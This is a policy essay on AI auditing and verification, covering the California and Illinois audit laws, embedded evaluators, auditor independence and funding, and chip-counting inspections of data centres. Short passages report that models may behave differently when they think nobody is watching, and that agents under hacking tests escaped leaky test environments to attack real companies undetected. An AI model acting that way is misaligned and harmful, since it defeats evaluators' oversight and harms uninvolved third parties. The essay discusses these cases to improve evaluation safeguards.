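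The registration law applies to audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out such an audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. To register, an auditor sends the state's Government Operations Agency its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses. The agency publishes this information and takes complaints from the public.

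The law requires an audit team to have the skills for the job, but it does not make auditors pass an examination before they register. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. A weak auditor could therefore register and work until somebody complained.

The rules for audit reports are more demanding. The auditor must list anything in the agreed scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. It must keep its supporting documents for ten years, so that an investigator could check the work later. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. This will make it easier for accountancy firms to start auditing AI, though they know much more about company records than about AI models.

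The second law creates the voluntary credential. Under *SB 813* (2026), as published on GovBuddy, the agency can designate an auditor that has shown expertise in assessing AI risks as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must explain their methods and how they handle conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor, but they have some reason to, because an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm that an AI system caused.

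The agency has yet to write almost everything an applicant would need to read, including the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedure for suspending an organisation that falls short. It must first consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law gave it until January 2028. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He also told the agency to open the registry by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early, but did not change the date from which auditors must register.

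If the agency keeps to the new dates, California's criteria will be public eight months before the first Illinois audits. An auditor could then prepare for both states at once, and a developer in Illinois could use the criteria to compare auditors instead of relying on their marketing.

The registry may be expensive for such a small profession. In 2025 the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. Many more may register, because the law also covers audits of ordinary AI systems, but a fee close to $100,000 would drive out small nonprofits.

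### The November recommendations

Newsom's order also asked whether California should require developers to embed designated auditors in their laboratories. These outside assessors would work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. The Government Operations Agency had until 16 November to advise him, with help from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Newsom presented the agency's 85-page report in Washington two days after the deadline.

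The report recommends independent testing and verification at every stage from training to release. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls this "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight". The state would set baseline standards, and licensed verification organisations would turn them into test procedures. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a Turkish news agency, these organisations would have sufficient access to the models to assess them continually and would give regulators their unredacted findings.

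Continuing access would provide most of the benefit of embedding evaluators in the company. Whether the company can decide each time what they may see matters more than whether they work in its building. Continuing access would also remove a weakness of annual audits, since a developer might train and release several models between visits.

The proposals would change the September laws by requiring developers to accept outside checks and turning the voluntary credential into a licence that the state could revoke. They are not binding, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The agency may therefore have to design a licensing system while it is still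 writing criteria for the voluntary scheme. It would be sensible to write criteria that work for both.

### Voluntary pledges

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. That could mean a laboratory that tests models for months or a consultant who reads policy documents for a week. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that chose the consultant would face few consequences.

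Anthropic had already gone further in mid-September, when it announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. NPR calls it the field's first embedded partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

An embedded evaluator's job is similar to that of the Americans who lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. People who are present every day learn what normal work looks like and can notice changes. An embedded evaluator could also see how a company's own staff use a model before its release and read incident reports before anyone edits them for the public.

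Records of ordinary use are especially useful because a model may behave differently during a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they don't believe anyone is watching. Missile inspectors didn't have this problem, because measuring an SS-20 didn't change its length. Evaluators can compare the records with test results, although a model that suspects constant monitoring might also behave well in ordinary use.

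The disadvantage of embedding evaluators is that they may come to think like the people they work with, since they eat together and hear the same explanations of why a deadline can't move. Rotating evaluators every year or two might help, and would still leave them time to understand a large AI company.

### Four working days with Astra

There are few potential AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Among the best known is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced models and also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. SecureBio tests what models know about biology. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards. The head of governance at Transluce, a research nonprofit, chairs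 the evaluators' industry group.

Illinois needs only enough auditors for the largest developers, so a small profession might manage the annual audits. Finding all the necessary skills in one organisation is harder. Someone excellent at testing models may never have examined a company's internal controls, and most accountants have never tested a model. Guidelines that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote with colleagues call for experts in subjects such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Mixed teams, like the one at the Akzo chemical plant in 1989, seem the obvious answer.

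Recent tests give some idea of how outside evaluations work when the developer sets the terms. Before publicly releasing its Astra model, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate it. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit that time, but then received only four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

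Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the short notice on the companies' bargaining power. A developer loses money every day it delays a release, and an evaluator that refuses a short test may not get to test the model at all.

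The Akzo inspectors spent even less time on site, but they had weeks to prepare and to write their report. An evaluator with a new model has to do most of the work while the developer is waiting to sell it. The Illinois audits should involve less time pressure, because auditors can read last year's records at any time of year. But auditors who want to test the newest model themselves will face the same pressure as SecureBio.

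AEF-1 let outsiders find out how little time SecureBio had, although it did not get SecureBio more time. Without the disclosure, readers might have assumed that a specialist had examined the model thoroughly. A short test is still useful if it finds a danger, but if it finds nothing, the evaluators may just have run out of time.

### When the test itself goes wrong

A different problem with evaluations emerged in 2026, when AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. Faulty test settings let some models reach companies that had nothing to do with the test. According to Newsom's order, agents in some cases worked undetected for months to hack other companies. Anthropic found its own incidents only when it reviewed old test runs.

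California is suing OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegation. But an outside auditor that ran a similar test could cause similar damage, and would then find it hard to criticise anyone else's precautions.

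Auditors should treat the test environment as inspection equipment and check it before relying on it. They could first run a harmless program that tries to contact a computer they control outside the environment. If the program succeeds, a model could also reach outside the environment. A second person could confirm that every system the model is supposed to attack is an imitation. Someone with the authority to stop the test also needs to watch it, and the contract with the developer should name that person.

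These checks would take a few hours and would not catch everything, because a capable model may find a way out that the harmless program did not try. The inspectors in Kazakhstan knew their generators had failed when the lights went out, but a leaking test environment may appear to work normally. Auditors would therefore also need to read the logs afterwards, including those of tests that seemed to go well.

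### What counts as an audit

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a large body of detailed rules. AI evaluators told NPR that they have no common standards for how they work with developers or what they put in their reports. Unless someone writes common standards by 2028, the first auditors will have to choose their own and certify that they followed them.

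AEF-1 mostly covers the conditions of an evaluation, such as time and conflicts of interest. An audit standard would also have to specify how much evidence is enough. Accountants deal with this by offering different levels of assurance. In an examination, they gather enough evidence to say with reasonable confidence that a statement is correct, while in a review they gather less evidence and say only that they noticed nothing seriously wrong.

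AI auditors could make the same distinction. An auditor giving limited assurance might read a developer's test records and interview the staff who made them. To give a higher level of assurance, the auditor might also choose some of the tests at random, repeat them on the same version of the model and compare the results. The two audits would differ greatly in cost and value, but a company could call either one an independent audit, so the published summary should state which kind it was.

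The standard must also define what counts as passing. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the question is whether a developer has "substantially complied". If a company promised 40 safety tests and carried out 39, most auditors would probably say it had. They might disagree if the missing test was the one for biological weapons.

California considered a more ambitious system. Under an earlier version of SB 813, which the State Assembly analysed in committee, an auditor could have checked a model against either state law or an "advanced safety standard", and a new state commission would have overseen the scheme. The law that Newsom signed dropped both the commission and audits against the advanced standard. The November report brings back part of the idea by proposing that the state set the standards.

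People who want audits disagree about how much the law should prescribe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries that companies will have their models tested for show and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both are probably right about some companies. A developer that already cares about safety may learn less from a compulsory audit than from a voluntary one, but the voluntary system gave SecureBio only four days.

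A trial audit in 2027 would help settle many of these questions. A developer could have two auditors examine the same framework separately, after a third party had planted a few faults in the records, such as a test report with the wrong date or a committee meeting that never happened. If only one auditor found the faults, the profession would learn about its methods before a mistake had legal consequences. Comparing the hours each auditor spent would also show how much work a proper audit takes.

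### Who pays and who publishes

Auditors depend on the companies they examine, even when they take no fee. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has acknowledged that working with unreleased models and using companies' products for free give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Britain's AI Security Institute faces the same pressure, although it has government money.

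Accenture's position at Anthropic is more awkward because another part of its business already helps Anthropic persuade companies to adopt its AI tools. According to NPR, neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. Nobody has accused Accenture of anything similar. But if it gives Anthropic a favorable report, critics will ask about the other contract, and Accenture could have prepared an answer before starting work.

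Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. UNMOVIC faced a similar choice between expertise and independence when deciding whether to hire UNSCOM's veterans.

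AB 1405 restricts these ties. An auditor may not check its own work or assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer in an important role on the matter under audit. Team members may not look for a job with the developer during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred an auditor from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards, but the signed law does not. An auditor can therefore apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, and may write a more favorable report in the hope of being hired. Dropping the longer ban may have made it easier to recruit auditors, since few specialists would want to spend a year barred from the companies most likely to hire them.

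Control over publication matters almost as much as money. Developers often describe outside tests in the report released with a new model, but may say little about how the evaluators reached their results. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control, and to give several outside groups the same access their own safety staff have.

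In Illinois, the developer writes the public summary, but state officials receive the auditor's report. Officials can therefore check the summary against the report, while the public can check it only against the redacted version. This seems a fair way to protect trade secrets, provided that the attorney general's office has staff with the time to read the reports and the expertise to understand them.

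### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company at 2025 spending levels, about as much as large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period. Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also support the idea. Siegel-Singh compares the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

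Their model is the TÜV, Germany's safety inspection system. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers. They had a strong interest in honest inspections, because a faulty boiler that passed inspection might kill their workers and destroy their property. An AI developer has less to gain from a strict assessor if other people would suffer most of the harm.

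With a pooled fund, an auditor's next contract would no longer depend on giving the developer a favorable report. The fund would not force a developer to open its systems, and a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying unless the law required it to continue. The fund's managers would also have a lot of influence, since a small nonprofit auditor they did not choose might have no other customers.

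California's report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. Developers would presumably still pay, much as Iraq's oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, but they could no longer choose the auditor. The report also suggests a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service. This is an odd choice because it would make each extra day of auditing more expensive.

Having the state assign auditors looks like the stronger remedy where audits are compulsory. A regulator that receives the unredacted findings can notice when an auditor is consistently lenient and stop giving it work. But officials would have to know enough to match auditors with companies, and they could face political pressure to choose a lenient auditor for a large local employer. They might also struggle to find an auditor without ties to the developer, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations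 in the world.

The two approaches could be combined, with a compulsory fund paying the auditors and the state assigning them. Neither would be ready by January 2028 unless legislators acted early in 2027, so developers will probably choose and pay the auditors for the first Illinois audits. An auditor could prepare for the doubts this will raise by publishing its methods, its other contracts with the developer and how much time it had for the audit.

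## Preparing to inspect data centres under an international AI agreement

No international agreement gives anyone the right to inspect AI data centres, and no inspectorate exists to do it. There is also no start date, unlike in Illinois, where auditors begin work in January 2028. Almost everything written about data-centre inspection is therefore a proposal.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

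An agreement would most need the United States and China, because they lead AI development. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November, a week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

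After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump's Commerce Department tightened limits that same week on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

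None of this lets an inspector visit a data centre. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions would also be among the hardest to check, because an outsider can count chips but can't easily tell whether an officer thought about an AI system's recommendation before approving it.

The incident channel could still be useful preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and they would probably need technical staff to do so. Those staff would be obvious candidates to help design inspections, because they would already have practised deciding with their counterparts which details to share. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security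 Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

### What inspectors would check

Most proposals focus on chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of them, which developers keep in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. As Baker points out, data and algorithms are much harder to track.

Each state would declare its large data centres and list the chips in each one. Inspectors would compare the list with the chips in the racks, much as missile inspectors in 1988 compared launchers with a declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes several physical checks. Inspectors would use each chip's unique identifier to confirm that the right chips are there. If the chips contain devices that record or limit their use, inspectors would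 look for signs of tampering. They would also check the site's security. It may be easy to confirm that the chips are safe from theft, but much harder to confirm this for a model's weights.

Inspectors could also compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. If a site has declared 100,000 chips and each uses about one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the site should draw about 100 megawatts. If it draws 130, the operator may have another 30,000 chips in the building, or very inefficient cooling. Power readings can't reveal a few hundred extra chips, though, because a hot afternoon could change the site's electricity use by a megawatt.

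Finding out what the chips have been doing is more difficult, because most chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a new model. Scher and Thiergart work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of their work suggests having data centres log their chips' activity. Inspectors could repeat a few of the logged computations on hardware that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They could also learn the usual power draw and network traffic of ordinary work, and watch for patterns that suggest training.

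A simple plausibility check would sometimes help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

Another approach is to make training physically difficult by slowing the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so slow connections would hamper training while still letting the chips serve customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, lists this as an option. It also calls for continuous on-site monitoring, probably by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices on the chips. MIRI acknowledges that indirect methods like these are hard to protect against a determined cheat, especially as developers learn to train models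 with less computing power or across several sites.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and gives the serial number and position of each. Checking them all would take weeks, so the inspectors choose some at random. An entry is false if its position is empty or holds a different chip.

If a share f of the entries is false, each entry the inspectors choose has a 1 − f chance of being true. The chance that all n entries in their sample are true is about (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore about 1 − (1 − f)^n.

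If a data centre lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 of the entries (1%) are false, inspectors need to check about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 100 entries (0.1%) are false, they need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance. If only ten are false, they need to check about a quarter of the site's chips.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries inspectors want to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site with a million chips, 300 checks would still be enough to detect a false share of 1%, but 1% would be 10,000 chips. Negotiators should therefore decide how many missing chips would matter and calculate the number of checks from that. If 1,000 missing chips would matter, the million-chip site needs about 3,000 checks.

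A state could also spread the missing chips across several sites. If it removed 100 chips from each of ten sites that were supposed to hold 100,000 chips each, inspectors who made 300 checks at one site would have only about a 26% chance of noticing. They would have to make 300 checks at each of the ten sites to get back to 95%.

These figures hold only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves, the hosts cannot move any chips once they know the choice, and every check of a false entry exposes it. If the inspectors missed one forged label in five, they would need about 375 checks instead of 300. Five pairs of inspectors, each taking ten minutes per chip, would need ten hours for 300 checks and 100 hours for 3,000. They could work faster by reading every chip in a server they had opened. But if the missing chips all came from the same few servers, they would learn little more from eight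 readings in one server than from one.

### Sites nobody declared

The sampling calculation does not cover undeclared sites, because inspectors can choose only from the chips on the list. If a state declares 100,000 chips at one site and keeps another 50,000 in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors could check every serial number on the list, find every chip in its place and still not know that the warehouse exists.

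*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests searching for undeclared data centres using infrared satellite images, which can show the heat they give off, and news reports and social media posts about construction. Data centres also need specialised equipment besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a customer with an undeclared site. Inspectors could visit declared sites during construction to check that builders do not add hidden rooms. The IAEA already checks the design of nuclear facilities in a similar way.

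MIRI recommends tracking chips from the factory, because the supply chain has few routes. If manufacturers have shipped 500,000 chips to a country, and the country declares 450,000 in use and 20,000 scrapped, it has to explain the other 30,000. UNSCOM used the same kind of accounting for Iraq's chemical imports, and its experience shows that gaps can be hard to interpret. A gap may come from hidden chips, but it may also come from smuggling, bad records or chips thrown away before the agreement began. Governments will find more of these gaps the longer they wait to start the accounts.

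Even good accounts may miss a state that trains a model across many small sites, each below the size that it has to declare.

### Baker's case for an incomplete system

Baker argues that governments should not wait until they can close all these gaps. He examined states' objections to nuclear inspections and expects three to matter most for AI: secrecy, cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. He argues that preparation could reduce each difficulty to a level that governments accepted in the nuclear case.

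According to Baker, inspecting data centres under an international AI agreement requires two large preparations. Engineers must develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are working on. Governments must also set up an initial system that, despite its gaps, has the legal powers and precedents to close them quickly once governments agree to. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones if the rules cover only very large-scale AI development in data centres.

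The IAEA's first inspections covered only research and experimental reactors, and during the 1960s they expanded to all the nuclear facilities a state declared. The negotiators did not design the inspections to find secret facilities. Some apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find these, or that most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone. Others thought governments would never accept inspectors with wider access.

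Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones it had declared. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA concluded that its existing agreements allowed it to take environmental samples and ask for design information earlier, and it began doing both. But inspectors also needed wider access, which required a new agreement with each state, usually approved by its parliament. These agreements took years longer, and some states have still not agreed.

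An AI agreement could avoid some of this delay. Inspectors might at first only count chips at the largest declared sites, even though the agreement would already allow them to visit suspected secret sites. A majority of member states could vote to approve new instruments or include smaller data centres, without each parliament having to ratify the change.

However, these powers may lead a government that fears intrusive inspections to refuse to sign. Baker also mentions negotiators' worry that states could use flexible rules to weaken a system as well as strengthen it. An incomplete system can also give false reassurance, as the IAEA's did in Iraq. The IAEA had about three decades to improve, and AI inspectors are unlikely to get that long.

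Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but this offers limited reassurance because hardly any state has tried to cheat under them. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Baker's argument seems most convincing for chip counts. They are cheap and reveal little sensitive information, and an inspectorate that had started them would already have staff and working relationships with data centres when governments decided to go further. The argument is weaker for checks on how companies use their chips, because an early version that leaked a secret could make governments less willing to accept a better one.

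### What has to be ready first

The later proposals largely agree on the order of work. MIRI thinks inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras "almost immediately with current technology" once states agree to let them in. It expects that checking how chips are used will need more research, particularly into chips that governments cannot tamper with.

MIRI claims only that the technology is ready. An inspection body would still have to hire and train inspectors, negotiate with data-centre owners and decide what counts as a chip. A small body might do this in less than a year if governments lent it people who already run data centres, since the missile inspectors started with less experience and had only five months.

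Ben Harack, who researches AI governance at Oxford, also wants to start with existing tools. In *AI Verification* (2026), which builds on a 2025 report he wrote with colleagues, he suggests that companies and governments could begin now with confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data secret while the chips process it. A developer could then run an agreed test on its private data, show an outsider only the result, and prove that it had used the right test and data.

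Harack doubts that confidential computing would protect state secrets, because the companies that designed it did not expect the United States or China to attack it. For those secrets, he proposes an extremely secure data centre that both sides oversee. As a developer trains a model, its hardware would produce a digital fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the data, but it would not match if the developer later changed the data. The developer would bring the data to the shared data centre, where a computer would compare it with the fingerprint and run tests. The testers could keep their tests secret too, so that the developer could not train a model just to pass them. Harack expects a fuller system of this kind to take "a few years".

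Under the draft treaty, by contrast, a technical body would keep developing better monitoring after the agreement took effect. This would let governments act sooner, but early inspectors would depend more on cameras and on being on site.

Hardware probably needs the earliest start. Inspectors can learn to read serial numbers in an afternoon, but they need the owner's help to add a secure logging device to a chip in a data centre. Manufacturers would have to design such devices, test them and build them into new chips, and companies would keep using many of their old chips for years. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk was late for similar reasons.

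### A software trial and a rehearsal with a fake warhead

The closest thing to a real pilot is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which Harack describes. The participants inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. It suggests that an evaluator can keep its test questions secret while a developer protects its model. But it tested only software, the partners were willing, and no inspectors entered a building or counted chips. No government or company appears to have published the results of a mock inspection at a data centre.

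Britain and Norway have shown how preparations for inspections can begin before a treaty exists. In 2007 their experts began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. The inspectors could not look inside the warhead, because its design was secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build a bomb.

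Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling a nuclear weapon in Norway in 2009. They swapped roles, so the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts and the British played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. This let both sides practise the whole process without exposing real secrets. In 2010 they held another exercise in Britain, which concentrated on managed access.

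They also built an information barrier together. This is a radiation detector in a closed box that shows a green light if the object has the agreed characteristics and a red one if it doesn't, without revealing the measurement. The hosts had to trust that the box wouldn't leak secrets, and the inspectors had to trust that nobody had rigged it to show green. Building it jointly let both sides examine every part.

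AI inspectors would need similar devices to confirm, for example, that a log contains no training run above an agreed size. The British and Norwegian experts were on friendly terms and had little reason to attack each other's equipment, but American and Chinese engineers would have to assume that the other side might try. That is a good reason to let them examine a prototype together before either government has to rely on it.

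### A mock inspection of a volunteer data centre

In this illustrative exercise, which nobody has adopted as a plan, a company volunteers a hall with 10,000 chips that its customers are using. It provides a site plan and a declaration listing the type, serial number and position of every chip.

Eight people play the inspectors: two chip specialists, two data-centre engineers, an electrical engineer, an auditor, a security expert and a leader who has worked on arms control inspections. The site's own staff play the hosts, joined by a lawyer and a representative of a customer whose data are held in the hall. A control team of three plants the discrepancies without telling anyone else, and two outside evaluators observe.

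The hosts receive 24 hours' notice and must record every chip they move from then on. The inspectors have 48 hours on site and may enter any room large enough to hold a rack. They may choose which servers to check, examine seals and read the main electricity meters. They may not connect anything to the network, read customers' data or take their own photographs. The hosts' technicians open the servers and take pictures when the inspectors ask. The hosts may cover sensitive equipment, but must find another way to show that they aren't hiding chips underneath.

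| What the control team plants | What a good inspection team would do |
|---|---|
| 100 false serial numbers in the declaration | Choose 300 chips at random and find at least one |
| A storeroom with 64 chips that is missing from the site plan | Measure the building, notice the gap and ask to enter |
| A broken seal that someone has glued together | Notice it, ask for a photograph and request the maintenance record |
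| A power cable that bypasses the main meter | Trace the cables instead of relying on the reading |
| 200 chips away for repair, with genuine paperwork | Confirm the repairs with the manufacturer and clear the hosts |

The repairs test whether the inspectors are fair. In a sample of 300, they should find about three false serial numbers and about six chips that are away for repair. A team that reports all nine as violations has caught the cheating but has still done badly, because it has counted repairs as violations.

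The evaluators would score what the inspectors found, whom they wrongly accused, how long they took and how much work they interrupted. They would also ask the inspectors to write down everything they had worked out about the customer's business, and the customer could then say how much was right. Britain did something similar when it tested whether a nuclear scientist could guess the purpose of a secret building.

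Even a team that does everything correctly would miss all the false serial numbers about once in 20 exercises, so the evaluators should look at how the team chose its sample as well as what it found. The organisers should also repeat the exercise with nothing planted, for the reason John Walker gave after the test ban exercise in Kazakhstan.

A company asked to host a practice inspection might reasonably worry about publicity if its staff made mistakes. The organisers could publish the lessons without naming the site. In return for hosting, the company would learn how to protect its secrets before an inspection it could not refuse.

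### Who should send the inspectors

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University brought together about 60 people for two days to study what arms control could teach AI governance. Two of the teams analysed the same database of 99 arrangements for checking compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, count 33 agreements, and Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count 31. Neither team explains the difference, but it doesn't seem to affect their main results, because both calculate percentages from the 99 arrangements and their figures match.

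The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 arrangements in agreements between two states, and under about 20 of the 38 in agreements among more states. An international body did the inspecting under the other 18. International bodies ran only 21 of the 99 arrangements overall, but they were responsible for 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. They also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties did.

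These figures show which arrangements negotiators chose, but not whether the arrangements worked. Some of the 99 arrangements come from the same treaty, so they are not 99 independent decisions. A right to demand a challenge inspection may also go unused, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. They would model its organisation on the OPCW and its monitoring on the network that detects nuclear tests for the test ban treaty. The inspectorate would constantly collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites if the data looked unusual or a state requested an inspection.

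Unusual data could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose this because governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. However, false alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. If the network checked 500 data centres every week and 1% of checks raised a false alarm, there would be about 260 false alarms a year, or 26 for each of ten inspection teams. The inspectorate would have to test its triggers on ordinary data centres for months before using them to send inspectors abroad.

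Chennery and colleagues propose starting smaller, with governments overseeing AI companies directly while they prepare an international inspectorate. This looks more realistic for the next few years. National evaluators could learn to check chips and logs at home, and some could later join an international body. If a treaty covered only the United States and China, each country would probably send its own inspectors, judging by the Uppsala data. But Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, so the two governments would still need help from many others.

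### Where the comparison with arms control weakens

Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge three problems with their comparison. One is that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors therefore can't establish a violation just by finding chips, as they could by finding sarin.

An agreement can partly avoid this problem by limiting quantities instead of purposes. If states must declare any training run above a certain size, inspectors don't have to decide whether the model is dangerous. Chemical weapons inspectors already work this way with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. But size is an imperfect guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

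The comparison with arms inspection is much weaker if governments want inspectors to judge the model itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. No equivalent measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors should probably inspect only chips and logs at first and leave models to the evaluators who already test them.

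Pay is a practical obstacle to recruiting inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The EU's AI Office has already struggled with a similar gap.

Most data-centre inspectors, however, could be electricians, auditors and server technicians, who can count chips, trace cables and check delivery records. The inspectorate would need a few AI specialists to examine logs and design tests, and could pay them more or borrow them through a roster. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than a tenth of the $131 million that Baker gives as the test ban organisation's budget for 2020. Governments could afford this, but might find it awkward to pay a specialist several times as much as the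 head of the organisation. Borrowing specialists would carry the same risk to company secrets as borrowing chemists.

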